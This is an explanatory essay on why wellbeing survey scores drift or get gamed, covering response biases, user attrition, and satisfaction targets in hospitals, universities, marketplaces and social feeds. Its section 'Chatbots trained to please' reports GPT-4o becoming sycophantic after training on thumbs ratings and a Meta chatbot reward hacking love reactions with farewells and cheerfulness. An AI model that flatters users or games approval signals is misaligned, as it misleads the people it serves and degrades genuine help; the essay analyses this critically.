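In four experiments, researchers randomly assigned when people started answering. One experiment followed law graduates and their partners before and after the bar examination. Most graduates kept a diary for six weeks, and their anxiety rose until the exam and then fell steeply. Another group gave their first report a week after the exam, when they were typically on holiday, and reported 0.84 standard deviations more anxiety that morning than the diary keepers did. This group had only 23 graduates, so the size of the difference is uncertain,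 but with the exam over they had no obvious reason to be more anxious.

Shrout and colleagues found median effects of 0.26, 0.34 and 0.16 standard deviations across the measures in their first three experiments. The effects were larger for bad moods and physical symptoms than for good moods. Students even reported more distress in their roommates the first time they were asked about it.

Other researchers have looked for the effect without finding it. Cerino, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect*, analysed seven studies of people's moods in daily life. A separate diary experiment with more than 1,200 women, mostly recruited through German universities and websites, also found no sign of it. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* didn't find it either.

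*Bias in Self-Reports* (Anvari, Efendic and colleagues, 2023) argues that these studies could have missed a real effect. In the diary experiment, some women first saw the relevant questions several days in. The seven mood studies had no control groups, so genuine changes over time could have hidden the bias. Anvari and colleagues ran three experiments with 5,285 people recruited online. A random half answered twice, and the rest answered only on the second occasion. The table shows how much higher the first-time respondents scored on that occasion in two of the experiments.

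| What people reported | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anxiety at that moment | 0.33 |
| Negative mood in general | 0.26 |
| Positive mood in general | 0.13 |
| Feeling vigorous | 0.04 |
| Symptoms of anxiety, depression or illness over two weeks | 0.12 to 0.13 |

In the remaining experiment, the repeat respondents had already taken a similar survey, but without the anxiety questions. When both groups answered those questions for the first time, their anxiety scores did not differ significantly. This suggests that practice with the particular question matters. If so, a platform that rewords its survey may turn all its users into first-time respondents again.

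The most relevant test for a wellbeing target measured life satisfaction. In *No Initial Elevation on Personality Self-Reports in an Online Convenience Sample*, Anvari, Arslan and colleagues asked 3,329 people to rate theirs. First-time respondents averaged 6.22 out of 10, and people who had answered two weeks earlier averaged 6.23.

Initial elevation therefore looks like a bigger problem for a company that wants to reduce anxiety than for one that wants to raise life satisfaction. It also seems unlikely to explain the German decline, which continued well beyond the second interview. However, the typical participant in two of the 2023 online experiments had already completed 23 studies on the same website, so ordinary users of an app might react more strongly to their first survey.

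If users' first reports of anxiety are a third of a standard deviation too high, a team that surveys them before and after a launch, with no comparison group, will measure a drop of that size even if the launch has no effect.

### When the same number means something else

People may also change the standards they judge by. *FITNET's Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioural Therapy Is Ineffective and May Impede Natural Recovery*, a critical review of an online treatment for adolescents with chronic fatigue, calls this response-shift bias. Patients' ratings can improve because their standards have changed, even if their condition hasn't improved. Therapists, and often the patients, then conclude that the treatment worked. According to the review, this is a particular risk when a therapy aims to change how patients perceive their symptoms.

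In 1999, the health researchers Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz set out the best-known account of response shift, in which people may change what they mean by a given score, which parts of life they think matter most, or what they think the question covers. After a year of poor recommendations, for example, one viewer might call an average evening "good", and another might start to take "worth your time" to mean "better than the other videos here".

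People's standards can also rise between surveys. Mark Fabian, who studies how to measure wellbeing, uses the term "scale norming" for cases in which people change what the points on a scale mean to them. Someone whose life has improved may still choose 7 because they can now imagine a much better 10, in which case the improvement wouldn't show up in their score.

These shifts are hard to measure because researchers can't observe people's standards directly. Benjamin and colleagues found that people's tendency to rate high or low only partly persisted over seven weeks, which suggests that individual rating habits change. But the average need not change if some people become more generous and others more severe.

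People also don't seem to rescale their answers after every change in their lives until they are back at their usual number. The economist Andrew Clark and colleagues found in 2008, using 20 years of German data, that life satisfaction tended to return to its earlier level after events such as marriage and divorce, but men who stayed unemployed remained less satisfied. If people always adjusted the scale to fit their circumstances, the effect of unemployment would have faded too. Kaiser and Lepinteur's finding that most people treat the steps of a scale as nearly equal also supports comparing answers, but it provides little evidence about whether the whole scale shifts over time.

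### Getting used to a feed

When satisfaction returns to its earlier level, people may have adapted, meaning that they really do feel as good as before. They may instead feel worse and have begun to call that feeling by the old number. Put very simply,

answer = feeling + leniency

where leniency is how generously a person currently turns feelings into numbers.

Suppose a feed becomes more hostile, and a user who used to rate her evenings on the app 7 out of 10 starts rating them 5. Six months later she is rating them 7 again. If she has stopped minding the hostility, her feeling has returned to 7 and her leniency is still zero. If she still minds it but has got used to worse evenings and rates them more generously, her feeling is still 5 and her leniency has risen to 2. The company sees a 7 in both cases, although in the second she is still worse off.

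Asking more people doesn't help, because every answer combines the same two unknowns, so the company needs another kind of evidence. It could ask her to rate her old evenings again by today's standards. If she now gives them a 9, her standards have probably changed. But this depends on her memory, and people may misremember the past to tell themselves that things have improved. Her behaviour, such as whether she has started muting more accounts, might also help, but habits can persist or change for many reasons.

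Even if a user has really adapted to the feed, that may not settle whether it is good for her. A person who no longer minds cruelty may feel fine and still have lost something. People can disagree about whether she is worse off because they disagree about what wellbeing is, and a better survey would not resolve that.

### When dissatisfied users leave

Imagine an app with 100 users, 60 of whom are satisfied. Over the next year, 20 of the dissatisfied users stop using it. Now 60 of the remaining 80 users are satisfied, so satisfaction has risen from 60% to 75% without anyone becoming happier with the app.

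This differs from nonresponse within a single survey because the missing people are no longer users. Even if every current user answered, the score would still be 75%.

The company could avoid the false increase by following the same people over time. Of the 80 users who stayed, 75% were already satisfied at the start, so their score hasn't changed. But that method leaves out the users whom the app served worst. Counting everyone who left as dissatisfied would keep the figure at 60%, but it would wrongly count against the app any users who left for other reasons, such as a busy new job.

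Household panels lose dissatisfied people too. In Van Landeghem's German and Swiss data, people who dropped out by the next round were generally less satisfied than those who stayed. When he limited the newcomers to those who stayed for at least three more years, their lead in satisfaction over experienced members grew by between 0.02 and 0.11 points. Dropout had therefore raised the experienced members' average while practice lowered it. These two errors can cancel, so the trend in such a panel can be flat even when both are present.

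New users lower overall satisfaction if they are harder to please than existing users. Suppose an app has 100 users and 60% are satisfied. If 100 more people join and only half of them are satisfied, overall satisfaction falls to 55%. A manager with a satisfaction target would have a reason to avoid recruiting these people, even if they found the app useful.

### What random assignment cancels

Random assignment removes drift that affects both groups equally. Suppose first answers are 0.2 standard deviations too high, and half of the answers in both the test group and the holdout are first answers. Both averages are then 0.1 too high, but the difference between them is correct. The difference also stays correct if practice makes everybody more critical or a gloomy winter lowers everyone's scores.

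Shrout and colleagues expect randomised studies to be resilient to initial elevation, though they warn that it can make an untreated group appear to improve after its first report. *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data*, however, finds that both the average and the spread of people's daily reports differed between the first day and a week later, and warns that such patterns could affect comparisons with control groups.

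The protection fails when the feed itself changes the drift. This can happen in three ways.

**Survey frequency.** Meta picks viewing sessions at random for its survey, so people who visit more often are likely to get more surveys. Suppose a new feed brings people back more often, and after a month only 25% of its answers are first answers, compared with 50% in the holdout. If first answers run 0.2 standard deviations high, the false effect is

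0.2 × (0.25 − 0.50) = −0.05

The new feed appears to have lowered satisfaction by 0.05 standard deviations. If the question were about anxiety, the same error would make the feed look beneficial. An error of this size matters because ranking's real effects on wellbeing are typically smaller. A company could avoid it by giving every user the same number of surveys, or by comparing first answers only with first answers.

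A survey score can rise because dissatisfied users leave. If the new feed drives away 20 of its 40 dissatisfied users and the holdout loses nobody, the new feed scores 75% and the holdout 60%. Retention figures would reveal the problem here because the test group has lost a fifth of its users, but smaller losses would be easier to miss. A reliable comparison includes everyone originally assigned to each group, whether or not they still use the app.

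A feed full of outstanding videos may make its viewers more demanding, so that they rate a good video 4 when the holdout group would rate it 5. Random assignment makes the two groups' standards alike at the start, but they can diverge later. The company could check for this by asking both groups to rate the same few videos. Different ratings would mean that the groups' standards or tastes had diverged.

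A company goal tracked over time lacks even this imperfect protection because it has no comparison group. If managers' bonuses depend on average satisfaction rising each year, a good team may miss its goal because users have become practised at answering the survey, and a bad team may meet it because unhappy users have left. Managers could also raise the average by surveying more people for the first time or by pausing surveys of regular respondents.

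### Rotating panels, fresh samples and imaginary users

One remedy is to replace part of the panel at regular intervals. Spain's official survey of living conditions replaces a quarter of its respondents every year, according to *Drivers of Subjective Well-Being Under Different Economic Scenarios*, so the whole sample is replaced over four years. Once such a panel is running, each year's sample contains the same mix of people at their first, second, third and fourth interviews. Repeated answering still affects the average score, but by about the same amount each year, so it no longer creates a trend.

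In the early years, however, practice alone can lower the average. Suppose a company starts a panel of this kind and practice affects its users as it did West Germans. The first year's average would be 0.49 points above the level for experienced respondents, because everyone is new. The excess would fall to 0.41, 0.36 and 0.34 points over the next three years and then stay the same. The company would record a false decline of 0.15 points between the first and fourth years, so it should wait until the mix of new and experienced respondents has settled before setting a target.

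A company can also survey a fresh sample each time, so that nobody has practice. Van Landeghem argues that this could be better than repeated interviews when researchers don't need to follow individuals. He compared the British panel with a series of surveys that interviewed different people each time. Those surveys showed no fall in British life satisfaction between 2009 and 2010, and the panel's trend was about 0.06 standard deviations lower. Large platforms have enough users to draw fresh samples for years, but they could no longer see whose satisfaction had changed.

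Fresh samples also consist entirely of first answers, which Shrout and colleagues suggest researchers might discard. A company tracking a trend can still use fresh samples, because a constant bias has little effect on comparisons between years. But if it wants to know how many of its users are anxious, it may do better to let people answer once for practice and discard that answer.

Some panels combine the two approaches. *Health in Germany* describes plans to add a fresh sample to a new national panel every two years to counter both dropout and practice effects. Comparing old members with new ones also gives an estimate of how much practice affects scores. Platforms could estimate this more precisely by randomly varying how many surveys each user receives. The British panel's random variation was a by-product of spreading out the interviewers' work, and Van Landeghem recommends building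 such variation into new panels deliberately.

Fresh samples don't help if everyone's standards are changing. In that case, researchers use anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people that respondents rate on the same scale as themselves. *Reporting biases in self-assessed physical and cognitive health status of older Europeans* lists vignettes among the main methods for studying bias in how people rate their own health.

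A platform might ask users to rate their own satisfaction and that of Maria, a fictional user who spends an hour a day on the app, enjoys about half of what she sees and sometimes stays up later than she intended. Suppose users rate Maria at 5 out of 10 and themselves at 6 this year, then Maria at 6 and themselves at 7 next year. Since Maria's description hasn't changed, users have probably become a point more generous in their ratings, and their own satisfaction is much the same as before.

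This reasoning works only if people judge Maria by the standards they apply to themselves, and they may be more forgiving towards strangers or more defensive about their own habits. The description must also mean the same thing each year. If most people come to spend three hours a day on the app, readers may picture Maria as someone with unusual self-control. Vignettes take much longer to read than a one-line question, so few people would answer them in a feed, and those who did might be unusually patient. A company could still use them once or twice a year to check whether a rising score reflects changed standards.

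No method that samples only current users will capture the views of people who have left. In the example of the 100 users, a fresh sample would still put satisfaction at 75%, even if the company fully corrected for practice effects and changing standards. To learn about the 20 who left, the company would have to sample everyone who was using the app at the start of the year and persuade those who had since quit to answer the survey.

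## What happened elsewhere when satisfaction scores were rewarded?

Response bias and drift can change a survey score without anyone intending it, but people usually have a reason to influence the score once money or careers depend on it. Hospitals, universities and online marketplaces have used satisfaction scores for years, and AI companies have recently trained chatbots on their users' approval. The damage seems to depend on who can influence the people answering, whether the score is public, and what each side stands to gain or lose.

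### Satisfied patients and healthy patients

Patients can tell whether a doctor listened, but often not whether they needed a scan. In *The Cost of Satisfaction*, Fenton, Jerant and colleagues (2012) studied 51,946 American adults from a national household survey. Participants reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their overall care from 0 to 10. The table compares the most and least satisfied quarters, adjusted for income, insurance, illness, earlier spending and many other factors.

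| Outcome | Most satisfied quarter | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of an emergency department visit | 8% lower | 16% lower to no difference |
| Odds of a hospital admission | 12% higher | 2% to 23% higher |
| Total spending on care | 8.8% higher | 1.6% to 16.6% higher |
| Spending on prescription drugs | 9.1% higher | 2.3% to 16.4% higher |
| Risk of death | 26% higher | 5% to 53% higher |

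One explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to unnecessary tests and drugs, some of which do harm. Another is that very ill people appreciate their doctors more because they depend on them more. Fenton and colleagues checked the second explanation by leaving out people with poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases, and the difference in mortality grew to 44%.

Some of the same researchers studied the question again in 92,952 people. *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and Fenton, 2019) reports no association between satisfaction and mortality before adjustment for health status. After adjustment, the most satisfied quarter had a 57% higher risk of death, but the association was significant only in women. If unnecessary treatment were the cause, it would be unclear why it didn't harm satisfied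 men as well. The paper instead suggests that satisfied women may have other characteristics that raise their risk.

One defense of the survey questions, in UCLA slides on the dispute, is that only patients can report whether a doctor explained things in a way they understood, and that a doctor can explain things well without prescribing anything.

The study is disputed evidence of how good a proxy satisfaction was for health before anyone rewarded it. It does not test Goodhart's law, because no doctor's pay depended on this household survey.

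### The dispute over pain questions

The US government's survey of hospital patients, known as HCAHPS, affects how much hospitals are paid. About 4,200 hospitals take part, and patients complete about 3.1 million questionnaires a year after going home. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs public health insurance for older Americans, has published the results since March 2008. It began using them to calculate hospital payments for patients discharged from October 2012, according to CMS's *National Implementation of the Hospital Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems* (2018).

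Some of the questions were about pain, including how often staff had controlled it well. Many doctors feared these questions rewarded them for prescribing opioids during an epidemic of addiction. In interviews for *Clinical perspectives on hospitals’ role in the opioid epidemic*, clinicians said the payment policy had contributed to inappropriate prescribing. One hospital doctor said everybody had focused on patient satisfaction because they didn't want a "not satisfied" on the pain question.

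Officials replied in a January 2016 webinar, transcribed by the Quality Reporting Center (2016), that pain scores had a negligible effect on a hospital's total payment and that the survey had never produced scores for individual staff. But hospitals could still give their doctors a stronger incentive to raise scores. The Society of Hospital Medicine, which represents hospital doctors, told CMS that many hospitals tied incentives for individual doctors or groups to the scores, although the survey was not intended for this. *Patient Age, Race and Emergency Department Treatment Area* cites surveys in which up to 43% of physicians had some of their pay linked to patient satisfaction.

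Prescribing more opioids probably does not improve satisfaction scores. Lee and colleagues compared opioid prescriptions for more than 31,000 surgical patients with the pain scores of 47 Michigan hospitals. ECRI (2017) reports that prescribing was not associated with either of the two pain scores, with or without adjustment for differences between patients. NEJM Journal Watch adds that most patients said their pain was well managed, regardless of how much their doctors had prescribed.

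Jena, Goldman and Karaca-Mandic (2016) did find a modest association between hospitals' pain scores and new opioid use in a much larger sample of 2,512 hospitals. Scoring at the 75th percentile rather than the 25th corresponded to about nine more new opioid users per thousand hospital stays, compared with an average of about 150.

Studies of individual patients have mostly found no difference in satisfaction when patients were prescribed fewer or no opioids. In *Impact of opioid-free analgesia on pain severity and patient satisfaction after discharge*, which covered 4,273 surgical patients in 25 countries, median satisfaction with pain treatment was 90 out of 100 whether or not patients went home with opioids. Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues (2021), in *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy*, found no change in satisfaction after a hospital cut its opioid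 prescriptions, but only 25 of their 113 patients had surgery after the cut.

However, these studies mainly test whether prescribing opioids raises scores, while the doctors complained that the scores led them to prescribe more. Both could be right, because a doctor who wrongly believes that opioids improve survey answers may still prescribe more of them. The target would then do harm without raising the score. A better test would compare how prescribing changed after the payments began at hospitals that paid doctors by their scores with how it changed over the same period at hospitals that didn't.

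CMS (2016) said there was "no empirical evidence" that the pain questions affected prescribing, but removed them from the payment formula to eliminate any financial pressure clinicians might feel. In January 2018, CMS replaced them in the survey with questions about how staff communicated about pain. Some people worried that even these might encourage prescribing, and CMS dropped them starting with patients discharged in October 2019, partly to comply with a new law on opioids.

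Removing the questions may have had a downside. According to an abstract reposted in Marginal Revolution's *How well did Medicare pay-for-performance work?* (2021), Liu, Gauri and Jindal found that pain management was the only measure of patient experience that improved in response to the payments. We can't tell from the score alone whether hospitals treated pain better or prescribed more. Another study, summarised by the American Hospital Association (AHA), found that patient experience improved more slowly after the payments began than before. Hospitals may already have made the easiest improvements when the scores became public in 2008.

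### Teachers who grade the people who rate them

University teachers have more influence over the students who rate them than doctors have over patients, because teachers set and mark their students' work. Many universities consider student evaluations when they decide on contracts and promotions. Students who expect higher grades tend to give higher ratings, but this might be because the teacher is lenient or because the students have learned more.

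The economists Scott Carrell and James West separated these explanations in 2010 with data from the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to teachers at random and gives everyone in a course the same exam. Teachers whose students did well in an introductory course tended to get better evaluations, but those students did worse in the more advanced courses that followed. Carrell and West suggest that some teachers prepare students for the exam at the expense of deeper understanding. Students rated these teachers higher, perhaps because they fill in evaluations before they take the later courses and find out how much they understood.

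A 2017 meta-analysis by Bob Uttl and colleagues covered courses in which several teachers taught separate groups and all the students took the same exam. It found almost no correlation between teachers' ratings and how much their students learned. Earlier reviews had reported a moderate correlation, which Uttl and colleagues attribute largely to small studies with unusually strong results.

Teachers have easier ways to please students than lowering their standards. In a German experiment published in 2018, researchers gave chocolate cookies to randomly chosen groups of medical students during a class. Those groups rated both the teacher and the teaching material more highly than the other groups did, although the material was the same for everyone. This shows that things other than better teaching can easily raise the score. It doesn't show how many teachers take advantage of that, or how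 much of the general rise in grades is due to evaluations.

### How marketplace ratings inflate

On online marketplaces, raters' sympathy for the people they rate often pushes ratings up. Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden studied a marketplace where employers hire freelancers and then publicly rate them out of five stars. Average ratings rose steeply over about a decade, more than better work could plausibly explain.

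They explain the rise as a feedback loop. A low public rating makes it harder for a freelancer to get future work, and most employers don't want to cause that or deal with the complaint that may follow. What counts as low depends on the average. When the average is 4.0, an employer can give a 4 for decent work without hurting the freelancer. Once enough employers have given a 5 out of kindness, the average reaches, say, 4.6, and a 4 makes the freelancer look worse than most. The next employer with a decent freelancer therefore gives a 5 too, which raises the average further. The loop stops only when nearly everyone has five stars and the ratings no longer help employers choose.

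The marketplace also began asking employers for private feedback that the freelancer couldn't see. Private ratings didn't rise the same way, and some employers who privately reported a bad experience still gave high public ratings. When the marketplace later started showing aggregated private scores to future employers, those scores began to rise too. The same people were rating the same kind of work on the same site, so publishing the scores is the most likely cause.

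### Coached answers and official happiness

Staff can also ask customers for the score they need. American car salespeople commonly tell buyers that the manufacturer treats anything below the top mark as a failure, and that their bonus depends on the score. The net promoter score is based on a single question about how likely a customer is to recommend the company. When companies tied it to pay, staff learned to beg customers for tens. Fred Reichheld, the consultant who introduced the score in 2003, has complained that companies spoiled it this way.

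Respondents may themselves benefit from high scores. In 2008, somebody recorded staff at Kingston University in London urging psychology students to give favourable answers in Britain's National Student Survey. The staff told them that if the department came bottom, employers would think less of their degrees. This was probably true, so even badly taught students had a good reason to report being satisfied. After the recording became public, the national funding body excluded the department's results for that year.

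The Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer extend this argument to whole countries. They support research on happiness but oppose making average happiness an official goal. They argue that survey answers are fairly trustworthy today, partly because little depends on them. A government that promised to maximise the average would have reason to adjust the questions or decide whose answers count, as governments have done with unemployment figures. Citizens would have reason to misreport their feelings to get the policies they want.

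Government manipulation of the survey seems a greater danger than lying by respondents. One person among thousands can hardly move a national average, so few people would bother to lie for political effect unless an organisation ran a campaign. Donald Campbell expected such campaigns in surveys of local services. A ministry can change the average by rewording one question. But Frey and Stutzer's argument is a prediction, and independent statistics offices could limit the manipulation they expect.

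### Chatbots trained to please

In these cases, people with something to gain influenced the satisfaction scores, or at least had a reason to. With chatbots, a training procedure can influence scores without any such motive. In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, each response receives one or more reward scores, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If a reward reflects users' approval, the model learns to do whatever tends to win it.

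In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

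Before the launch, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, because its standard tests looked good and a small group of users had liked it in a live trial. Such trials judge a model partly by thumbs ratings, which were also used in training, so the trial could miss the same problems the training did. OpenAI calls its account an early assessment. Because it changed several things at once, nobody can tell how much of the flattery came from training on thumbs ratings.

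Meta ran a cleaner experiment, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would get a "love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction. The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

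| Weight on predicted love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. When one user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version wished them well and said "bye" in reply after reply. Both versions trained to earn hearts also ended about half as many replies with a question as the baseline did.

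Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, their field's term for substitution by an AI system. They say it was visible only at the higher weight, although "bye" had already become almost three times as common at the lower one. The farewells can't explain most of the 28% gain in hearts. If messages with "bye" stayed twice as likely to get a heart, the extra ones would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, the most visible change. Some users may really have preferred that tone, particularly in role-play and conversations about relationships, where the gains were greatest. But the helpfulness score, which came from a model trained on expert judgements, fell by 16%.

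The gains are also small in absolute terms. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so a 28% increase means 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000.

The prediction model worked well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained for love reactions (hearts), its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. Even after training, it correctly predicted which version would get the most. The failure was that hearts didn't reliably reflect the quality of the answer. Meta had chosen them partly because new users who gave hearts were more likely to be active in their second week, but, as with long comments on a feed, getting people to give more doesn't necessarily make them come back.

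### Training on wellbeing instead

In August 2026, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues proposed in *Position* that AI companies offer at least one optional mode that they design and judge by users' long-term wellbeing. Researchers would compare groups of users with established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Users who agreed would also answer follow-up questions days or weeks after a conversation, for example about regret or progress towards their goals. Companies would first use these answers only to evaluate the model, and would train on them only "where validated".

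Such answers are slow and scarce, so Anderson and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict from part of a conversation how it will eventually turn out. They respond to the objection that long-term measurement is noisy and intrusive by arguing that companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can also shape people's lives and which nobody audits.

Evaluating a measure before training on it is sensible, but can't guarantee that the measure will stay reliable once it becomes a target. Meta's hearts also looked like a good measure until the company trained a chatbot to earn them. An assistant that someone consults daily could reduce reported regret by helping them make better decisions or by persuading them that a bad decision was fine, and a follow-up question about regret would reward both. The paper does recommend separate limits on manipulation and unjustified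 agreement. These limits would matter more as the wellbeing answers gained weight in training.

### Which of these conditions hold for a feed?

A feed combines several of these situations, because different parties have different kinds of influence over a survey answer.

| Party | Influence over the person answering | Sees the answers? | What depends on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | Makes the video and can beg for good ratings | Usually not, but sees how many people the video reaches | Audience and income |
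| Company staff | Design the app and choose the survey's wording, timing and sample | Yes | Bonuses and promotion, if the score is a company goal |
| Ranking model | Selects what the person sees before the question | Trains on them | Which version of the model the company keeps |
| User | Decides what to answer | Only their own | Future recommendations |

Viewers are unlikely to inflate their ratings out of sympathy as long as their answers stay private. Someone who gives a stranger's video 2 out of 5 doesn't expect anyone to lose a job over it. That could change if a platform published each creator's satisfaction scores or based pay on them, since viewers would then know that a low rating hurts the creator. Popular creators might also tell their fans that only a 5 counts, as car salespeople tell buyers.

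Platform staff have more opportunity to influence their survey scores than hospital managers do. CMS wrote the hospital survey, requires approved methods and samples patients all year round, partly to stop hospitals from improving their service only when an annual survey is due. A platform usually writes, runs and scores its own survey. If it ties bonuses to the results, the staff with the most to gain will also control the questions.

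The ranking model most resembles Meta's chatbot. However, it can only choose among existing posts, while a chatbot can write whatever earns approval. Creators who mass-produce videos with AI tools reduce that difference. The weight on the survey prediction also matters, since Meta's chatbot lost four times as much helpfulness when the weight on hearts tripled. Meta's Reels feed gives videos with high predicted survey answers only a modest boost, so its good published results are weak evidence about a feed that ranks mainly by such predictions.

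## Does a wellbeing target stay independent of engagement?

A platform already counts every visit, so a wellbeing survey is worth running only if its scores sometimes move differently from engagement. Yet a company can bring engagement back into the target without meaning to, by choosing a survey question that predicts visits, refusing to launch changes that reduce visits, or relying on quick behavioural measures because wellbeing itself moves so little.

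### A question about coming back

Most survey questions in a feed ask what the viewer thought of a video. Researchers at Meta instead asked people to rate, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". *Retentive Relevance* (preprint 2025, published 2026) compares this question with two older ones, which ask whether the video was worth the viewer's time and whether it matched their interests. Meta collected the answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025, with a separate sample for each question.

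The researchers then tried to predict whether each person would return to watch videos the next day. Their basic model used 28 days of past behaviour, that day's activity, details of the video and some background about the user. They added the answers to this model one question at a time.

| Information in the model | Survey answers | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
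|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | None | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus likelihood of returning | 63,708 | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus worth your time | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus match with interests | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. That isn't very surprising, since people's answers about whether they will come back are an obvious predictor of whether they do. Differences between the three samples might also explain some of the gap, because the paper gives a single baseline for all of them.

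The paper treats the other two questions' failure to predict visits as a reason to prefer the new one. That makes sense for a company that wants to predict visits, but the result is ambiguous for anyone who wants a measure of value independent of visits. Answers about whether a video was worth the time may fail to predict the next day's visit because they are mostly noise, or because they measure something that visits don't. A company that selects questions by how well they predict retention will discard such questions in either case.

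The question about returning also can't separate enjoyment from compulsion. Someone who scrolls every night and wishes they didn't could truthfully answer "very likely".

The three questions overlap. *Retentive Relevance* reports correlations between each user's average answers within a topic: 0.63 between the likelihood of returning and "worth your time", and 0.58 between the likelihood of returning and matching interests. A correlation of 0.63 means the two sets of averages share about 40% of their variation. The published version gives that correlation a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.65, correcting the preprint's interval of 0.71 to 0.75, which didn't contain the estimate. The correlation with "worth your time" was higher for motivation, learning and DIY (0.69) than for celebrities, technology and fashion (0.51). People might come back for celebrity videos without thinking them a good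 use of time, though the paper interprets the difference as the question adapting to different kinds of value.

To use the answers in ranking, Meta trained a model to predict them, partly from its existing predictions of engagement. The system gave a video a fixed boost if the predicted chance of a favourable answer was above 76% and demoted it if the chance was below 38%, with larger demotions for lower chances. In a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026%. Reports of content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%, so the feed probably got better at avoiding videos people disliked. None of the published results measures satisfaction or wellbeing.

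The preprint stated that engagement signals fail to capture "long-term user satisfaction". The published version drops that phrase from its abstract and acknowledges that next-day predictions and a two-week test can't establish effects on longer-run value to users.

The question about interests gives another reason not to select questions this way. It did not improve the next-day predictions, but Meta now uses it on Reels and says that ranking by it improved retention. A question can apparently be a good target, even by the company's own standard, without being a good predictor of one person's next visit.

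### A fall in visits

A survey question unrelated to return visits can still end up serving retention if the company won't accept fewer visits. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes how this happened to Facebook's survey on whether posts were good or bad for the world. A team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad, and the feed demoted those posts.

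In early tests, people saw fewer objectionable posts, but they also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results "good except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and said this had motivated the team to try a different approach. The second version demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left a larger number of objectionable posts in people's feeds, and neither sessions nor time spent fell. Facebook approved that version.

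Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that no change to the feed was "ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", and that the people talking to the newspaper had no decision-making authority. His statement could be true even if usage was the deciding reason among several. It is also about time spent, while the summary is about sessions. On this point, the written summary seems better evidence than his general denial.

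The episode is hard to judge, though. Roose and colleagues don't report the size of the effects, so readers can't weigh the improvement against the loss of visits. They also don't say how long the tests ran, and sessions might have recovered later, as viewing time did after YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. Even a lasting fall could mean either that people missed posts they had enjoyed or that a calmer feed gave them less reason to keep checking. And the survey asked about the world, not the user's own life, so this was not strictly a wellbeing target.

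A rule against launching changes that reduce visits also distorts what a company learns from its past launches. Suppose satisfaction and visits are unrelated, and staff propose 100 changes. About 25 raise both, 25 raise satisfaction but lower visits, 25 do the reverse and 25 lower both. If the company launches only the changes that raise both, satisfaction and visits will have risen together in every launch. An analyst who studied only those launches would conclude that raising satisfaction also raises visits.

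### How many answers does it take?

A company can weigh wellbeing against visits only if it can see wellbeing change. As Cunningham and colleagues reported, changes to ranking typically move broad measures of wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations. The number of answers needed to detect an effect of d standard deviations is roughly

answers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The last column of the table assumes a 2% response rate, as at Google.

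| True effect, in standard deviations | Answers needed per group | Surveys needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 314,000 |
| 0.02 | 39,000 | 2.0 million |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 7.8 million |

A test has two groups, so the totals are twice as large. The largest platforms could run a test this large occasionally, but not for every small change they test. Comparing each person's answer with an earlier one would cut the required number of answers by about half if the two have a correlation of 0.7. But the same person would then have to answer twice, which few people do when only 2% answer once. More answers also don't reduce response bias, which can easily produce a false effect of this size.

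Visits are much easier to measure than wellbeing because the platform records them for everyone, and Meta could detect a 0.03% change in sessions within two weeks. A launch committee may therefore see a small but reliable loss of visits next to a wellbeing result that it can't distinguish from zero, even if wellbeing has improved. The committee can then base its decision on visits even if no one on it thinks they matter more than wellbeing.

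Facebook also had this difficulty with satisfaction. In a 2020 document quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, staff described their measures of users' sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". An Instagram experiment that hid like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but had no measurable effect on general wellbeing. One platform at the 2024 workshop concluded that "a narrow scope works". Platforms can, for example, reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but increasing general wellbeing is quite difficult.

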